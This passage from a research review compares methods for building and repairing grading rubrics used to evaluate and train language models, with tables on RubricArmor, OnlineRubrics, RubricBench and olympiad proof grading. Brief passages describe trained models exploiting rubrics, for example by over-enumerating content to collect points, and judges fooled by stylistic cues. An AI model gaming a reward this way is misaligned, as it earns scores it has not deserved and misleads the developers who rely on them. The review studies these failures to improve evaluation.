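Two partial versions show which steps matter. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote an answer that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect and no quality judge checked it. Asking a model what is wrong with a rubric therefore helped much less than having it write a bad answer that passes the rubric and confirming that the answer is bad.

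The version that only described defects lowered accuracy on one set of difficult conversations from 74.7% to 69.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects can penalise valid answers. The confirmation step may therefore protect unusual solutions as well as catch errors, although the experiment didn't test unusual solutions separately.

The rubrics hardly grew during repair. On one benchmark, their average length rose from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement there must have come from rewording or replacing criteria. Accuracy levelled off after the first few rounds as fewer attacks succeeded. That means the attacker had run out of flaws it could find, but the rubrics may still have had others.

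In training, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, though some of the wins were by less than a percentage point. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, from 28.9% to 33.6%. The next-best method, RocketEval, which turns each question into a checklist, reached 32.4%. Without the length adjustment, Zhang and colleagues' method did slightly better than RubricArmor.

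Both systems use one language model for nearly all the roles in writing and repairing the rubric. Separate calls can recover knowledge that the model left out while writing criteria, but they help much less when the model lacks that knowledge. For example, an attacker without the knowledge that freezing ruins vaccines can't plant that defect deliberately. It might introduce it by accident, but the reviewer is the same model and would have no reason to object. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric.

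### Adding criteria during training

An attacker who tests a rubric before training has to guess how a model will exploit it. Once training has begun, developers can look at what the model does. People often think of criteria only when they see outputs, as Shankar and colleagues found in their study of criteria drift. A language model can similarly read outputs at every training step and suggest new criteria.

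Rezaei and colleagues built such a system, called OnlineRubrics. A model called the *extractor* compares pairs of answers and writes the new criteria. For each prompt, the system goes through these steps:

1. The model being trained writes eight answers, and a control model writes eight more. The control is either the model as it was before training or the version from the previous training step.
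2. The extractor receives the existing rubric and one answer from each model. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into criteria and gives each a positive weight. It does this for eight pairs.
3. Another call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge scores the trained model's answers on the original and new criteria together.
5. The training algorithm, GRPO, updates the model using those scores.

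As written, Rezaei and colleagues' algorithm uses the new criteria only for that update. When the same prompt comes up again, it extracts criteria again, starting from the original rubric and the model's latest answers.

Comparing answers is a sensible way to choose criteria, because an omitted criterion affects an update only if the outputs differ on it. But comparing two answers can't reveal a fault they share. The instructions make this limit stricter by barring the extractor from using its own knowledge to add a criterion that isn't based on one of the answers. If both delivery plans ignore temperature, the extractor shouldn't add a criterion for it, even if it could identify the need for one.

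Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with o3-mini as the extractor and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table's rubric scores come from new prompts with human-written rubrics only. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer on general requests. The GPQA-Diamond column, which covers science questions with known answers, shows results for models trained on expert science and mathematics problems instead of everyday requests.

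| Source of the reward | Rubric score | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
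| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, control from before training | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, control from previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval to 55.0%, from 46.4% with human-written rubrics. The gain shrank to 2.4 points after adjustment for length, so much of the original gain may come from longer answers. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain was 1.9 points, or about four of the 198 questions. Consistency across benchmarks makes chance a less likely explanation for the gains, but they are modest.

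The single-answer version tests whether comparing answers matters. The extractor saw one answer at a time and added whatever criteria it thought were missing. The trained model's rubric score rose above the original model's and was almost as high as with pairs, so a developer who looked only at rubric scores would have seen almost no difference between the two methods. But its score on GPQA-Diamond, which has questions with known answers, fell below the original model's, although by only about two questions.

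Adding fixed general criteria gave worse results than adding nothing on two of the four measures in the table. This fits Ryu and colleagues' finding that catch-all criteria did little to improve a trained model's answers.

Some of the new criteria did address faults. One required the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", a common way for models to exploit rubrics that mostly reward content. Others concerned evidence, practicality and the handling of uncertainty. Rezaei and colleagues found these themes by having a model summarise the changes. They didn't have experts check how many of the new criteria were correct.

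*DR Tulu* (November 2025), from a team led from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, also changes rubrics during training, but for a model that searches for sources and writes long research reports. The criteria can draw on information the model finds while searching, which partly helps when the extractor lacks relevant knowledge. For example, if one attempt finds a page on vaccine storage, that page could supply a criterion about temperature. The extractor would still have to judge whether the source is reliable and the point important.

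*DR Tulu* and OnlineRubrics expand what a rubric covers, while Tian and colleagues' method replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between outputs. All three depend on a judge to apply the new criteria correctly. If the judge credits content missing from the answers, as the one in *MetaRubric* did, adding even a good criterion gives the model another way to earn undeserved points.

### When the new criterion is wrong

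Rezaei and colleagues use a chemistry question to show why rubrics need new criteria, though the example also shows how adding them can fail. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. The rubric has one criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky.

A rubric gives two answers full marks. Both say to bubble the gas through limewater, which turns milky because calcium carbonate forms. The first adds "This reaction is specific to CO2", and the second adds that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions. Rezaei and colleagues treat the first addition as a merit that the rubric fails to reward and the second as accurate but unnecessary.

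The first addition is false. Sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, because it forms calcium sulfite, which barely dissolves in water. To rule it out, a chemist can first pass the gas through acidified potassium dichromate, which removes sulfur dioxide and lets carbon dioxide through. Calling the test specific does little harm in a school experiment where carbon dioxide is the only likely gas. But the user asked about an unnamed reaction, and some reactions give off sulfur dioxide.

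Suppose an extractor treats the claim as a strength and adds a criterion that awards 3 points for stating it. The weight is hypothetical, but the scores illustrate the problem.

| Answer | Original rubric | With the new criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Says the test is specific to carbon dioxide | 9/9 | 12/12 |
| Warns that sulfur dioxide gives the same result | 9/9 | 9/12 |

The original rubric did not score the error, but the repaired one rewards it and penalizes the better answer, so training would teach the model to make the false claim.

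Suppose the true reward should include −3 for the claim. Leaving it out makes the reward wrong by 3 whenever an answer contains the claim. Adding it with a weight of +3 makes the reward wrong by 6, which loosens Rezaei and colleagues' own bound on the training error instead of tightening it.

The second answer's remark about solubility also has some value. If carbon dioxide keeps bubbling through limewater, the milkiness eventually clears because the calcium carbonate turns into soluble calcium hydrogencarbonate. Someone who didn't know this might see clear liquid and conclude that there was no carbon dioxide. The second answer doesn't explain this and understates how readily acids react with calcium carbonate, but an extractor that penalised every remark about solubility would discourage a useful warning.

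Rezaei and colleagues made up this example to explain the method, and they don't report that o3-mini wrote such a criterion. The mistake is still telling, because they had as much time as they liked to choose a clear case of a missing merit, and they chose an error. An extractor has to make similar decisions about eight pairs of answers for every prompt, and no person reviews those decisions before the model learns from the result.

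### How strong the extractors were

A difference between two outputs becomes a useful criterion only if the model extracting criteria notices it and correctly judges its value. Both get harder as the outputs become better than what that model could have written. The published training experiments don't test this, because in each one the model that wrote the criteria was more capable than the model trained on them.

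| Study | Model that wrote or extracted criteria | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Tkachenko and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B |
| Rezaei and colleagues | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-4B |

*DR Tulu* trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which is also far from the strongest available. None of these results involves a trained model stronger than its extractor.

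Rubricon's ranking experiment comes a little closer. GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for ranking the answers of eight models, some of them newer and stronger than itself, such as GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rubrics still agreed better with the experts' ranking than rubrics from rival methods did. But the experiment combined all eight models in one correlation, which mixes the harder task of separating two very strong models with the easier one of telling either apart from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.1 was also only slightly weaker than the strongest models. Tkachenko and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the rubrics will keep working as models improve further.

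Yang and colleagues instead varied the model that wrote the rubrics, giving five models the same test pairs. Their results suggest how far repairing a rubric can make up for having a weaker model write it.

| Test set | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, before repair | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, after repair | GLM-5.1, before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | 62.1% | 73.6% | 85.4% |
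| RM-Bench: chat, mathematics, code and safety | 78.9% | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| Difficult conversations from RewardBench | 74.7% | 78.7% | 72.6% |

On RM-Bench and the difficult conversations, Gemini's repaired rubrics did slightly better than GLM-5.1's unrepaired ones. On JudgeBench, repair raised Gemini's score by 11.5 points, but it still trailed GLM-5.1 by almost 12. JudgeBench probably depends more on the rubric author having the correct answer, which further rounds of attack and repair can't easily supply. The test pairs stayed the same, so the comparison measures the effect of a weaker rubric author, not of a stronger evaluated model.

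Developers training the strongest model available could use that model as its own extractor. The extractor would be about as capable as the model whose outputs it compares, but would share most of its mistakes. It might catch an error that appears in only some answers by comparing them with the others. But if the model wrongly treated limewater as a test specific to carbon dioxide, most of its answers would repeat the claim, and the extractor would probably count the claim as a merit when comparing them with answers that left it out.

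## Whether an incomplete rubric is better than none

Every evaluator misses things, so an incomplete rubric is better than none if the judge makes fewer mistakes with it than without it. A judge with no rubric might also overlook the frozen vaccine, or mark the rail plan down because trains seem slow.

An incomplete rubric could be better or worse than none. It gives the judge some of what its author knew, which helps a judge who knows less. But it also permits the judge to ignore anything not listed, as Chen and colleagues point out in their survey.

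### Olympiad proofs graded with and without a scheme

Ma and colleagues ran this comparison on their collection of expert-graded olympiad proofs. Six models graded the proofs out of 7, using different materials. The table shows how many points, on average, their scores were from the experts'.

| Judge | No materials | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
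| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

The marking scheme reduced every judge's error more than the reference solution did. Judges given neither were too generous, by 0.9 points on average for o3 and 2.6 for GPT-4o. o3 overrated the weakest proofs most, scoring those worth 0 to 2 points about 1.7 points too high.

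For proofs worth 5 to 7 points, o3 gave scores 0.8 points higher with the materials than without them. If the scheme had made o3 reject many valid proofs, those scores should have fallen. But the collection contains few unusual proofs, so this is only weak evidence that the scheme doesn't make o3 reject valid ones of that kind.

A judge given the original scheme has a built-in advantage because the experts had used it too. Adding that scheme to the reference solution reduced o3's error by 0.37 points, but the two replacement schemes, which the experts had never seen, reduced it by only 0.17 and 0.13 points, barely more than the margin of error.

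### Human-written rubrics, model-written rubrics and none

*RubricBench* extends the comparison to everyday requests, code, science and safety. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Seven model judges then chose the better answer under three conditions, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

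| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge did better with its own rubric than with none, but five of the seven gained less than 5 points. Human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points.

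One experiment gave Gemini 3 Flash deliberately incomplete rubrics, with only two randomly chosen human criteria per request. Most requests had four to six criteria, so the rubric usually left out at least half of them. The model was still right 75.4% of the time, 19 percentage points more than with no rubric.

However, the benchmark's design exaggerates the advantage of having a rubric. Its pairs were selected to be likely to mislead a judge without one, for example because the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long or sounded more confident. This is why two of the judges did worse than guessing. A rubric would probably help less on ordinary pairs.

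The model-written rubrics fell short partly because they omitted many of the human criteria. Five methods of generating them recovered between 26% and 54% of those criteria. Strict but unnecessary criteria also made up 13.7% of what the models wrote, compared with 8.4% of what people wrote.

In one case, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate. The model-written rubric checks the calculation, so it wrongly fails that answer and passes one that assumes 3%, an error the rubric doesn't list.

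Using a model-written rubric can also be worse than using none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as both rubric writers and judges. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and about 10,200 human preferences from the PPE collection.

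| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the request alone lowered the judges' accuracy by 10 to 16 points in every column. On JudgeBench, both judges did worse than chance. Ties may explain part of this. Both answers in each JudgeBench pair came from GPT-4o, so they would often meet the same general criteria and tie, which lowers accuracy if a tie counts as wrong.

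Seeing sample answers undid most of the harm, but the judge still did slightly worse than with no rubric in three of the four columns. Only the refined rubrics beat no rubric in all four. To refine them, Shen and colleagues split a criterion into narrower ones if more than two of the eight samples met it. They then removed duplicates and any criteria that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong one's. Like Rubricon's pruning rule, removing criteria that favour the weak model could delete a good criterion that only strong models fail.

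### Judges that did nearly as well without one

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, a study from NVIDIA (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), found little benefit from rubrics when models had to accept or reject whole proofs. (This is a different group from the Mahdavi team that built RefGrader.) The NVIDIA team trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,000 graded proofs, with a rubric in some runs and without one in others. They then tested it on 204 proofs from 2025 contests, which were harder than the training proofs. Few of the test proofs were correct, and the correct ones came from stronger models.

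| Judge | Share of accepted proofs that were correct | Share of correct proofs accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no rubric | 22.9% | 100.0% | 37.2 |
| Untrained, with rubric | 24.5% | 99.9% | 39.3 |
| Trained and tested without rubric | 54.0% | 94.6% | 68.8 |
| Trained and tested with rubric | 39.7% | 99.0% | 56.7 |
| Trained without rubric, tested with one | 59.7% | 95.1% | 73.4 |

F1 combines the two shares and is high only when both are. The judge trained with rubrics accepted nearly every correct proof but let through more flawed ones. It may have learned to rely on the rubric instead of checking the reasoning, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The best judge trained without a rubric and received one only for the test.

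Mahdavi and colleagues report mixed results, although they conclude that adding a rubric brings no significant gain. On proofs from Ma and colleagues' collection, a rubric raised the untrained Qwen3-30B's F1 from 54.8 to 70.8, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 76.0 to 79.9. Some of this gain may come from the built-in advantage described above, because the experts had graded those proofs with the same schemes.

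The two studies also got different results when models had to choose the best of several proofs. Both used the same 29 problems, with 16 proofs for each. Ma and colleagues found that o3 chose much worse proofs when it had no marking scheme. In the NVIDIA experiments, rubrics and reference solutions didn't help GPT-OSS-120B, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them. With so few problems, one different choice changes the accuracy by more than 3 points.

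The most recent comparison, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), had 14 models grade 48 flawed solutions to the 2025 USAMO. In the Full setting, the judge had the reference solution and marking scheme. In the Blind setting, it had only the problem and the solution to grade. The paper measured agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, with large disagreements counting more than small ones.

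The best Blind judge's agreement with the experts was 0.53, compared with 0.76 between two experts. Full judges' agreement with the experts was 0.06 higher on average, but none reached 0.70. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better as Blind judges. They often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

This experiment can't measure unlisted errors, because Ospanov and colleagues planted each error to match a deduction in the marking scheme. They also made the flawed solutions by damaging the reference solution, so none took a different approach that the scheme might have rejected. The test excluded both failures that make an incomplete rubric risky, and the materials still helped only a little. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the test used only 48 solutions to six problems.

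### What could reconcile the results

The quality of the rubric explains the largest differences. With the same judge and the same pairs, replacing a model's rubric with a human one raised Gemini 3 Flash from 58% to 85%, and refining the rubric raised GPT-4o from 43% to 73%. Changes that large suggest that whether a rubric is better than none depends on how good the rubric is.

A rubric helps most when it contains information the judge lacks. In another NVIDIA test, the problems had numerical answers and the correct answer served as the rubric. Among the solutions that the untrained Qwen3-30B accepted, the share with the correct answer rose from 60% to 92%. But when GPT-4o writes criteria from the request alone and then judges with them, the criteria give it no new information and only commit it in advance to what it happened to come up with. This may be why such rubrics did badly on JudgeBench,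 where the judge has to work out which answer is right.

The judge's ability also matters. In Ma and colleagues' table, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made the largest errors without materials and gained the most from the scheme. But a judge can also be too weak to use a scheme. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3.5-9B overscored Ospanov and colleagues' model-generated flawed proofs by 0.6 points when Blind and by 3.2 points with the full materials.

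How far a proof departs from the reference solution could also explain some of the disagreement. A grading scheme should help most when a proof follows the expected route, and may help less or even do harm when it doesn't. The NVIDIA results fit this idea, since rubrics helped less on the unfamiliar proofs, but those proofs also differed in difficulty and source. A test would need to sort the proofs by method and compare Full and Blind grading within each group.

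### Combining a list with the judge's own view

Several grading designs keep the rubric but also let the judge consider things it doesn't list, which makes the scores somewhat less consistent.

A catch-all criterion, such as "every step is valid", covers errors the rubric doesn't list. It doesn't prevent false rejections, because an unusual answer still loses the same marks on the other criteria, and it can cause additional false rejections. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B check each step of a proof separately and reject the proof if any step failed. The share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 79% to 36%.

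Results also depend heavily on how strictly the judge interprets such a broad instruction. The NVIDIA team tried three general prompts for judging proofs without a rubric. On the 204 contest proofs, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 99% of the correct ones with one prompt and 45% with another.

An overall score alongside the rubric can address both failures. In the delivery example, the lorry plan scores 10 on the rubric and the rail plan 5. Suppose a well-informed judge gives them overall scores of 0 and 10, and the final score weights the overall score by $\lambda$ and the rubric score by $1-\lambda$. The lorry plan then gets $10 - 10\lambda$ and the rail plan $5 + 5\lambda$, so the rail plan, which is better, wins only if $\lambda$ is more than a third. A judge who doesn't know that freezing ruins vaccines might give both plans 9, in which case the lorry plan wins for any $\lambda$ below 1.

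Scores become less consistent between judges as the weight $\lambda$ increases. If two judges' overall scores differ by 4 points, their final scores differ by $4\lambda$, even when they agree on every criterion. A small weight keeps the scores consistent but corrects little.

Developers could instead use rubric-free comparison to flag answers for human review. One judge compares two answers with the rubric, another compares them without it, and a person looks at the pair if the judges disagree. This could detect both false rejections and unlisted errors. The rubric score stays as consistent as before because flagging a pair doesn't change it. However, the reviews take people's time, and the reviewers may introduce inconsistency.

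Flagging every disagreement between the rubric and a rubric-free judge could produce many false alarms. Suppose the rubric picks the wrong answer in 100 of 1,000 comparisons, and the rubric-free judge is right 70% of the time whether or not the rubric is. The judge would disagree with 70 of the rubric's 100 mistakes, but also with 270 of its 900 correct choices. If both tend to make the same mistakes, this check would catch fewer than 70. It would be more useful for monitoring a whole training run. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the two methods picked different winners on most prompts, which should lead any developer to investigate.

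Evan Chen, a coach who writes as vEnhance, argues for fewer criteria. The traditional olympiad scale he describes gives 7 for a solved problem, 6 for a tiny slip and 5 for a small gap. It then skips to 2 for a lot of genuine progress, 1 for significant progress and 0 for busy work. A contestant does best by simply trying to solve problems.

Under an additive scheme, a contestant who finds the half worth 4 points in each of two problems scores 8 and beats a contestant who solves one problem completely. On the traditional scale, the first contestant scores 4 and the second scores 7. Chen says he would happily publish the rubrics for his own contest but would hesitate to publish the IMO's, because he would then have to tell his students which small items earn points.

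A scale like this doesn't penalize a complete solution for taking an unusual route, since the only criterion is whether the problem is solved. It also covers errors that no one anticipated, because a proof with a serious flaw hasn't solved the problem. It is harsher on unfinished work that uses unusual methods. For example, an incomplete proof using coordinates traditionally gets no points at the IMO.

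Graders have fewer items to interpret, but each disagreement can change the score more. If they can't agree whether a gap is small, the score could be 5 or 2. A model in training would also get little guidance on problems it can't yet solve. The evidence on whether finer scores help is mixed. Ma and colleagues found that o3 chose much better proofs with scores from 0 to 7 than with a verdict of correct or incorrect, while the NVIDIA team found no consistent advantage.

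Chen and colleagues describe a more radical design by Ikezogwo and colleagues, for tasks with many valid answers. The judge lists and counts the errors it finds in the answer instead of checking for required content. This should avoid most false rejections. Nobody has to foresee the errors, because the judge lists them after reading the answer. However, two judges who notice different errors will give different scores, and neither will count an error it can't recognise.

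### When the output is beyond the judge

Judging work better than your own is still hard without a rubric. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o chose between pairs of its own answers without a rubric and was right only 55.6% of the time. That is barely better than guessing, even though the judge was as capable as the model it judged.

Rubric-free judges may also owe some of their apparent skill to noticing style. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts it only if the proof contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time on one set of graded proofs, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. Models often failed at geometry, and some of the best models separated sections with hyphens. Cues like these could badly mislead a judge on a new model's work, where polish may be a weaker sign of correctness.

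Even a stronger judge can miss errors on hard problems. GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs by the weaker GPT-OSS-120B, although all 48 had critical errors. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five attempts fixed this.

Removing the rubric can help with novel solutions even when the judge doesn't know enough to catch an unforeseen error. Suppose a judge doesn't know that freezing ruins vaccines. Without a rubric, it might give the lorry and rail plans equally high marks, which is wrong but better than the rubric's 10 and 5. It still misses the unlisted error, but it no longer marks the rail plan down for using a train. This depends on the judge assessing unfamiliar plans fairly, which some judges don't do. When Blind and without its reasoning mode, Qwen3.5-27B scored the model-generated flawed proofs 3.4 points too low on average.

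A rubric can help a judge grade a task it doesn't understand well enough, if the rubric's author understood the task better. The human-written rubrics in *RubricBench* helped judges in this way. For an unsolved research problem, there may be no such author. Ospanov and colleagues note that writing a good marking scheme without a reference solution is an open problem. A scheme written by someone who understands less than the judge could make the grading worse by holding the judge to the author's idea of a solution.
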